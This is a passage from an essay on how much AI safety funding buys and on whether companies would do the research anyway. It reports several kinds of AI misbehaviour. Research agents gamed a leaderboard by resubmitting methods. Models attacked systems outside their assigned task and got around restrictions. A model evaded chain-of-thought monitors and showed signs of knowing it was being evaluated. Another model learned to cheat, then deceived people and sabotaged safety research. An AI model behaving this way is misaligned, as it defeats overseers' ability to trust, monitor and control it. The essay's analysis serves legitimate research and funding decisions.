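where $k$ is the fall from one doubling. For a field that spends $2 billion, the first doubling costs another $2 billion, the second $4 billion and the third $8 billion, all for the same benefit.

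With such a curve, the difference between average and marginal returns matters a great deal. By the break-even test described earlier, $10 billion pays for itself on American lives alone if it lowers the probability of extinction by 3 in a million. Suppose each doubling of spending lowers it by 2 in a million. Raising spending from $2 billion to $12 billion is about 2.6 doublings, which lowers the probability by about 5 in a million, well above the break-even level. Another $10 billion is less than one further doubling and lowers it by only 1.7 in a million. The whole $20 billion would still pass the test, because it lowers the probability by nearly 7 in a million and the test requires 6, but the second $10 billion would be better spent elsewhere.

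Jones's shorter formula, in which 1% more spending always cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level, gives almost the same curve. If the risk is 1%, the formula implies that each doubling of spending lowers it by about 70 in a million, 35 times as much as in the example. So even people who agree on the shape of the curve can disagree widely about how much to spend.

There are two decent theoretical reasons to expect each doubling of funding to bring a similar gain. First, we don't know how hard the problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $2 billion and $4 billion as between $4 billion and $8 billion, and so on, then each doubling adds the same chance of reaching it. Second, research often depends on the best idea rather than the average one. If the value of ideas follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are rare, the best of 10 is worth about 2.9 times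 the average idea, the best of 20 about 3.6 times and the best of 40 about 4.3 times. Each doubling of the number of ideas therefore adds roughly 0.7 times the value of an average idea.

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety research as a whole follows such a curve. Returns could also rise at first, as they did for solar panels, or stay near zero until researchers make some crucial discovery. A logarithmic curve is a reasonable default for a funder with no better information, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the next doubling of funding will buy any more safety.

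### Automated researchers

The most detailed evidence on turning money into findings comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could improve the behaviour of other AI models without human help. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The ten problems they targeted included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page or file.

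For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the others' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model and added the score to a shared leaderboard, and the agent started again.

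The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and his co-authors combined scores on three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one of them. They barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model, and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

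The agents found a method that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through awkward or hostile simulated conversations. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. The agents therefore depended on people having built several good tests of the same failure, so even a donor who cares only about alignment has a reason to fund evaluation research.

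For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This exaggerates the agents' lead because the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

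The humans were also at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. They treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a fair contest. In that division, people choose the tests, agents try many methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

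The costs make that division attractive. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and one person working a full eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude the graphics processors, the literature survey, and building the benchmarks. Even so, hours of routine research on problems of this kind have clearly become cheap.

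The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. Removing the literature survey in a sycophancy test reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each version was run only once. Giving the agents a researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference, but by then they had already read the research that such ideas draw on. If automated research builds on published research, funding human researchers may still have a large effect by giving the agents better ideas to vary.

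In another trial, closer to commercial practice, Chen and his co-authors gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the result came from the same type of audit that Sonnet had been trying to score well on, and it covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more.

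The August study is one of several successes. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and compliance with jailbreaks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes agents that studied how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, these agents outperformed human researchers. All of this work comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, though, so outside replication would be valuable. Anthropic has released the code for the August study, which should make that easier.

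Some limits are more fundamental. Chen and colleagues studied only failures for which good tests already exist, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. More serious failures might appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

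### Gains in a model that people use

Findings reduce risk only when they reach systems in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the tests that accompanied the model's release in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Several kinds of misbehaviour became much rarer:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions succeed at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
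| Harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work, without rules on asking for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office work, with those rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Model tries to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

The approval rules apply to users by default, so the fall from 8.0% to 3.0% better reflects what users gained than the larger fall from 18.8%. OpenAI designed these office tasks to be difficult, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary use.

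Astra's resistance to hidden instructions is probably the best example of research leading to a safer product. OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker that searches for instructions the model will wrongly follow. The security company Gray Swan then tested the model with its own attacks. But OpenAI doesn't say what this training cost, and it changed many other things between the two models, so nobody outside the company can work out how much safety each dollar bought.

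Other results were less encouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, and Astra in none. Yet when the British AI Security Institute tested Astra for much the same weakness, using difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

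The institute doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected these results. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests gave little evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI tried to check for the same problem in its coding simulation by removing every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This check helps, but it misses cases in which a model suspects an evaluation and doesn't write that down.

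*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. That seems too pessimistic about the resistance to hidden instructions, where success or failure is fairly easy to see. The worry is more serious for deception, since a model that deceives better would also do well on many tests.

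These problems persisted while spending on AI safety grew. The spending may still have helped, because the models were also becoming more capable, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with less research. But a funder can't assume that a larger budget will be enough for safety research to keep up with the models.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second AI system can read it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers may look like honest mistakes, but its reasoning may show that it chose them on purpose. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought.

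OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating reasoning and better able to control what it writes, and it sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to. The system card attributes most of the decline in monitorability under ordinary conditions to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra can also do more tasks without writing any reasoning, so a monitor has less to read.

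Several details make these findings less alarming. Many came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better than those that had access only to its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. It also says the model is better aligned than Sol overall, but part of the evidence for this comes from reading the chain of thought, and lower monitorability weakens that evidence.

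The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and it doesn't think the model's new architecture explains the increase in control. Outside experts are nevertheless worried about the architecture, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. The experts mainly fear that other companies will copy and extend the design until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

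Safety research can lose value as models change. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring models' chains of thought valuable but "fragile". Work on this kind of monitoring is worth less if later models write down less of their reasoning. Benchmarks have a similar problem, since somebody has to keep renewing them. A funder might therefore prefer methods that would survive a change of architecture, or support several kinds of monitoring, including methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

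### Why nobody can state the risk reduced per dollar

Safety researchers can't count AI catastrophes the way a vaccine programme can count infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that no responsible developer would put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and studies of a model's internal activity, and then judge what the results imply about the real danger. People may agree that a method closed 85% of the gap on a deception benchmark and still disagree about whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe by half or hardly at all.

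It is also hard to combine several results into one estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Three tests always pass a safe model, and each mistakenly passes a dangerous one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the model passes all three, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.09%. But if the tests share a flaw, so that a dangerous model that passes one always passes the others, the chance is still 2.2%. A funder who paid for the second and third tests and assumed they were independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 25, because those tests added no information.

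Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could make such errors worse. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Agents might run many individually sound experiments and still combine them into a badly overconfident judgment that the next system is safe. The argument implies that cheap agents are least helpful for the judgments most important to estimating risk reduced per dollar. It is consistent with the August study, which deliberately used failures with clear tests.

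Measurement is therefore worth funding. Song and colleagues call quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research, and note that better measurements would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until those measurements exist, funders could at least ask grantees to predict their results on tests that somebody else will choose. This would show which grantees can reliably use funding to produce findings that hold up, though it wouldn't yield a figure for catastrophic risk.

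### Steady progress, or too little time

Researchers who favour more technical work can point to repeated success with problems they have learned to measure. They turned vague worries about deception and sycophancy into tests, then found training methods that improved the scores. Some of the improvements carried over to new tests and larger models. If AI agents can do much of this work, safety research may speed up as AI becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues think automating this part of alignment could soon become practical.

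The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in alignment research, drew a very different conclusion. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) said that alignment research was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In 2023, MIRI had begun to shift towards seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explaining the danger to the public. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that it had become relatively more hopeful about such an agreement, while continuing to support some technical research. A member of its communications team wrote in a forum discussion started by the user Roko that, by the end of 2024, MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before, although it had set up a new team for technical work on governance.

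Much of this disagreement depends on whether partial progress makes people safer. Suppose making a superhuman AI safe will take ten more doublings of research effort, and there is time for only three. If each doubling removes part of the risk, those three are well worth funding. If an AI is either aligned or fatal, three doublings save nobody unless someone also delays the dangerous system. On that view, funding research alone is a mistake however good the research is, but research becomes valuable if governments agree to a long enough pause.

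The August study should make someone with MIRI's view a little more hopeful, since it shows that some research can go much faster than it did in 2024. It shouldn't change their mind completely, because MIRI is worried about systems smarter than people, whose failures may not resemble the ten in the study and may be too subtle for people to test. The optimists can make their case without believing that alignment is nearly solved, because less capable systems can also do serious harm, and making those systems more reliable is useful whatever happens later.

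MIRI's new strategy is not obviously more tractable, either. One commenter on Bourgon's post predicted that the institute would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Another wrote that if alignment work can't go faster, capabilities work has to go slower. Both could be right, and a funder who agrees with MIRI about alignment still has to estimate the chance that governments will agree to stop.

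### What money can't quickly buy

Even if research works, the field may not be able to use much more money at once. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a successful nonprofit, announced plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support at least 20 fellows annually, run more workshops and create a technical governance team. That growth is rapid but small in absolute terms, since twenty organisations doing the same would add about 300 researchers.

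New researchers also need experienced supervisors. If each senior researcher can supervise four newcomers and it takes five years to become senior, a sudden tenfold increase in funding will mostly raise salaries or pay for poorly supervised work. AI agents could take over many of the newcomers' tasks, but senior researchers would then have even more results to judge. Bowkis and colleagues say that choosing between research directions is hard to supervise because it is hard to check whether the choice was right. Since researchers take years to become senior, fellowships and longer contracts may do more good over ten years than they appear to do in the first two.

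An organisation can be short of money even when the field as a whole has plenty. MIRI tried to raise $6 million in a December 2025 fundraiser and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Much of MIRI's current work is on governance and communication, so its shortfall is only weak evidence about laboratories' funding.

Computing power is easier to buy than experience, though large experiments are expensive. A university could easily afford the August study's 30-minute training runs on one processor, but not to study how a frontier model behaves over several days of work and repeat that for hundreds of proposed methods. OpenAI says that even monitoring Astra for misbehaviour takes significant computing power. A shared computing facility for safety researchers could help, especially if it let them repeat expensive experiments that companies have reported.

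Access to the most advanced models may be the hardest thing to buy, because their developers decide who gets it. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could see its chain of thought on only two of them. It had to compare some results with the older GPT-5.5, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Another million dollars would have let more people study the data, but it wouldn't have given Apollo more time with the model. Song and colleagues call for secure facilities in which outsiders can examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. A funder can pay to build them, but evaluators will get the time they need only if developers agree or governments require it.

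## Would companies do the research anyway?

AI companies already pay for a great deal of safety research. A donor who funds a new way to detect deception in AI models may therefore be buying something a company would have produced a year or two later. In that case, whether the grant is worthwhile depends on what would have happened without the method in the meantime.

### What 18 months are worth

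For research, a funder can estimate the counterfactual value of a grant as

$$\text{value of the result}\times\text{chance that it would otherwise be missing when needed}$$

A result can be missing because nobody would have produced it, or because somebody would have produced it too late.

Suppose a foundation can pay for a method of finding hidden flaws in the AI systems that run power grids. With the grant, the method will be ready in 24 months. Without the grant, a company will develop the same method in 42 months, so the grant brings it forward by 18 months. Suppose also that a dangerous flaw will turn up once in the next ten years, is equally likely to do so in any month, and will cause $200 million of damage unless the method is ready.

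| When the flaw turns up | Chance | With the grant | Without the grant | Damage the grant prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–24 | 20% | Too late | Too late | None |
| Months 25–42 | 15% | In time | Too late | $200 million |
| Months 43–120 | 65% | In time | In time | None |

The grant is worth 15% of $200 million, or $30 million, which would be a good return on $10 million but a poor one on $40 million. If the foundation knew when the flaw would turn up, the grant would be worth the full $200 million if the date fell inside the 18-month window and nothing otherwise, however good the research.

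The company might also never develop the method. If there is a 20% chance of that, the grant also helps when the flaw turns up after month 42. The chance that the method would otherwise be missing when needed becomes

$$0.8\times 15\%+0.2\times 80\%=28\%$$

and the grant is worth $56 million. So a fairly small chance that the company never delivers nearly doubles the value of the grant.

Faster AI progress can have the opposite effect. If the company could finish in 27 months instead of 42, and everything else stayed the same, the window would shrink to three months and the grant would be worth only $5 million. Timing matters less for harm that happens continually. If hidden instructions in web pages cause losses every month, having a defence 18 months earlier prevents 18 months of losses.

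### What three companies published

A funder can estimate what companies will do without grants by looking at what they have already done. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best.

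| Topic | Share of papers | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | Remains well covered |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) | 24% | Remains well covered |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Remains well covered |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Remains well covered |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% | Grows somewhat |
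| Honesty | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 3% | Remains neglected |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3% | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | Remains neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Remains neglected |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0% | Grows somewhat |

The forecasts are based on three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful.

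Companies have less incentive to research model organisms. These are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it, much as biologists study disease in mice. Publishing such work might alarm the public and give governments evidence for new rules. It might also make a company easier to sue, since a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew about the danger.

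Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. If systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be hard to say which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent such accidents. Safety by design means building AI on safer foundations than today's neural networks. That could take many years, and the first results might be less capable than existing products.

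Delaney and colleagues warn that their count misses unpublished research. They found no papers on multi-agent safety partly because their search missed relevant Google DeepMind work that lacked the right title words or had a first author from elsewhere. They also left out the values of company leaders, because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. This may be a serious omission, since they suspect Anthropic's interest in interpretability owes more to its history and values than to commercial incentives.

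### How the forecast has held up

Two years later, the forecast looks too pessimistic about multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) refers to the company's 2025 framework for interactions between AI agents and to newer work on traps that agents may encounter. It also announces up to $10 million in funding for outside researchers, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British public funder ARIA. Another of the company's papers, on the safety of highly capable AI that emerges from many interacting systems, helped inspire the funding call, according to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion.

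But the same call supports the conclusion Delaney and colleagues drew from their forecast, that the topic might progress slowly without outside money. Google DeepMind itself says that no lab can solve the problem alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million each, so the fund could pay for about ten of the largest.

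The forecast was also too pessimistic about model organisms, at least at Anthropic. In November 2025, its researchers described a model they had given information about cheating on programming tasks. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered such work and might continue it against the usual incentives. A funder who leaves the topic to companies therefore relies heavily on one company's priorities.

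Safety by design is harder to judge. Companies' general-purpose models have become very good at writing formal proofs, which the most ambitious designs would need. But companies have not adopted the approach itself. The leading AI systems are still large neural networks, and nobody can prove much about those directly.

Delaney and colleagues didn't cover harm from systems already in use, and companies publish little about it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only six of them concerned effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and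 sycophancy, and none of those six covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. These are rough counts, based on keywords in titles and abstracts.

Universities don't automatically fill such gaps. Only 6% of their papers were on high-stakes matters. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examined 2,182 safety papers from across the field, found that 72% were about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. Only 0.4%, or about nine papers, audited an AI system. One reason, Strauss and colleagues argue, is that companies hold the records of how people use their products. A grant to study chatbot addiction may therefore achieve little unless a company or a government also provides access to the data.

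### Why ARIA cancelled an £18 million award

ARIA had to decide in 2025 whether companies would do some of its research anyway. One strand of its Safeguarded AI programme was meant to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In its June 2025 call for proposals, ARIA offered a single £18 million award for this strand, to run through 2026 and 2027. The winner had to be a British non-profit with excellent security and a board committed to the interests of humanity. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, but they could set up a separate non-profit. ARIA had also offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals.

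ARIA asked every applicant to predict how their results would improve over the two years, taking into account general progress in AI. This prediction is in effect part of a counterfactual estimate.

Applications closed on 1 October. Around that time, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, concluded that he would probably reject them all. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and measurements by the research group METR showed the same trend. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA was about to pay for would arrive "soon by default".

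It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could abandon the selection so late. He mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. ARIA announced the change on 28 November 2025 and moved the £18 million to the programme's tools. ARIA had good reason to stop because, according to Ammann, it looks for achievements that are unlikely without its intervention.

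General-purpose models were soon writing difficult proofs without expert help, which supports Dalrymple's prediction about capabilities. In terms of the earlier example, the company's date had moved earlier, and little of the window was left.

However, the award would also have created a secure non-profit to develop advanced AI under a public-interest board, which no company was going to create by default. Faster AI progress arguably makes such an organisation more valuable. Dalrymple's reasons for stopping concern capabilities, so they justify cancelling the technical work better than giving up the organisation.

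The same test should apply to the tools that received the money. Dalrymple expects AI companies to welcome them as training material for new models, which suggests that companies might have built something similar themselves. But he argues that better AI models will make the tools more useful, whereas better models made the cancelled research less necessary. A funder who can't predict how fast companies will move can reduce the risk of waste by choosing work that becomes more valuable as they progress.

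### Crowding out and hiring

If a foundation pays for research that a company needs, the company may also spend less of its own money on it, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on defences against hidden instructions, and companies respond by cutting their own spending on them by $4 million. Total spending on these defences then rises by only $6 million. If the companies move the $4 million to other safety research, the foundation has in effect funded that research with part of its grant. If they use it to make their models more capable, total spending on safety research also rises by only $6 million.

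Grants are most likely to crowd out company spending on research that companies need to sell their products, such as training on human feedback. The risk is lowest for research that companies have little reason to do, because a company that spends nothing on a topic has no spending to cut. So the incentives that Delaney and colleagues studied can also help a funder guess how companies will respond to a grant.

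Grants can also lead companies to do safety research. Control research aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outsiders first showed that it was promising. An early grant could therefore be worth far more than the papers it funds, because companies might continue the work.

A matching requirement is a less reliable way to attract money. ARIA required the winner of its £18 million award to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. But a donor who provided that sum might otherwise have given it to a different safety project, in which case the requirement would not have increased the field's total funding.

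The same problem arises with people. Strauss and colleagues note that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. If a new institute hires ten researchers and six of them leave other safety teams, the field gains only four. If their old employers replace three of the six from outside the field, it gains seven. ARIA wanted applicants to show, ideally with signed letters, that outstanding people had agreed to join them. This helps in judging whether a team can succeed, but a funder who wants to know what its grant adds would also ask what those people would otherwise be doing.

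Some moves between employers help even if the total number of researchers stays the same. A researcher who leaves a company for a university may be freer to publish, and one who joins an independent evaluator can check the work of former colleagues. But if a foundation trains evaluators and companies then hire them, the companies may test their models better, while fewer people outside the companies can judge those tests.

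### The value of an independent evaluation

Delaney and colleagues make an exception for safety evaluations, which they think governments and philanthropists should fund however much companies spend on them. Companies want evaluations that reassure customers and regulators, but a failed test can delay a product, so they also have a reason to make their tests too easy. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this, because a firm with easier tests may attract more business. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest.

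Suppose one in five new models has a dangerous flaw. A strict test catches 90% of the flawed models, a lenient test catches 50%, and both pass every safe model. A model that passes the strict test has a 2.4% chance of being flawed, compared with 11% for one that passes the lenient test. If buyers can't tell which test a company used, they have to be wary of both, and a careful company gets little credit. An evaluator with no stake in the result could vouch for the careful company, so honest companies benefit from independent evaluation too.

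A second evaluator may also find what the first one missed. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's test with decoy targets but sometimes attacked targets outside its task in the British AI Security Institute's simulation. The tests differed too much to show that OpenAI's was lenient, but anyone relying only on OpenAI's result would have had a more favourable picture of the model.

Independent scrutiny is still patchy. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute found that even companies with relatively full safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. It also urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its safety advisory group. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI and the grades depend on judgment, so a low grade is only modest evidence that a company is dangerous.

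The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. The reviewers worked mostly from public material and a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A grant can make an evaluator financially independent of a company, but without access to the company's models, the evaluator still has to rely on the company's account of them.

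### When companies keep results private or stop the work

Even if a company does the research, others may not benefit, because the company may not publish it. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities they tracked published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Companies can also have better reasons for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence against jailbreaks may help attackers get round it, so companies may do more work on robustness than they publish.

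Other developers can't use a method that a company keeps secret, whatever the company's motive. If one of five companies develops a way to prevent a catastrophic failure and keeps it private, the other four could still cause that failure. A grant that produces a published version gives those four a method they would otherwise lack, even though the research already exists.

Companies can also stop doing safety research. OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and disbanded it the following year, though one of its leaders, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic to continue similar work. More recently, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own when their models approach dangerous limits, some of them citing their competitors. Those pledges didn't cover research budgets, but the same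 competition could easily lead companies to cut research that has no commercial use.

The timing of such cuts matters because competition may be fiercest when AI is most dangerous. Suppose there is a 25% chance of an intense race between companies. In a race, there is a 60% chance that they neglect a particular safety method, and otherwise the chance is 20%. On average, the method will be missing 30% of the time. But if three-quarters of the danger comes from races, the chance that it is missing when needed is

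$$0.75\times 60\%+0.25\times 20\%=50\%$$

A funder who used the 30% average would undervalue the grant by two-fifths.

This is a strong reason to fund some research that companies currently seem willing to do, in case they stop. But public funders can stop too, as ARIA did after a few conversations. A funder who wants to guard against companies stopping has to commit money for years, which makes the money harder to move elsewhere if companies do the work after all.

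## Does safety research speed up dangerous capabilities?

A grant for research that a company would have done anyway wastes money, but a grant for research with a large capability spillover could do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous AI systems.

Safety research could speed up dangerous capabilities in three ways. A safety method may make models more useful, since a model that interprets instructions correctly is both safer and a better assistant. Or the method may add little to a model's abilities but make it presentable enough to sell, which attracts investment in larger models. Safety work can also strengthen a frontier AI company by giving it skilled staff, useful findings and a good reputation. Much of the debate concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that began as safety research and helped turn language models into a mass-market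 product.

### How human feedback became a product

In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same question, and people mark the ones they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People have to judge only a sample of answers, because the reward model can score the rest.

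Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly, instead of defining human values formally. Most researchers he talked to thought human judgments would be too expensive to train on. He wanted to prove them wrong so that the field could move on to the harder problem of what to do when people can't tell a good action from one that only looks good.

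ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* that earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and that RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite, a change that users, governments and the media saw as a major improvement. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Google and Microsoft were soon competing to catch up or stay ahead.

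Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important to the industry's profits at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

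One critic replied to Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less successful GPT-3. Christiano answered that an OpenAI model trained with a reward model was only modestly better than one trained on highly rated answers. The critic pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies and apparently had no RLHF. Neither comparison isolates what RLHF contributed. OpenAI may have changed other things between its two models, and the claim that Bing's chatbot had no RLHF rested on an outsider's guess. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF.

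Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they used numbers. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, or 2–5% of the critic's estimate of total investment in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These guesses cover the whole product, and RLHF was only part of it. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI up to 2020 would make very powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

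Christiano also doubted that delay would have helped much. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in a rush, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those show the failures that matter. A commenter objected that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush. That is true, but RLHF researchers couldn't have caused that decision by choosing not to develop RLHF.

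He took the third route more seriously. He thought the big argument that he and his colleagues did harm was that people motivated by safety helped to train language models at all, whatever method they used. Researchers also take their skills with them when they change employers, even when nobody publishes anything new. The critic noted that Anthropic was the only other frontier laboratory with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

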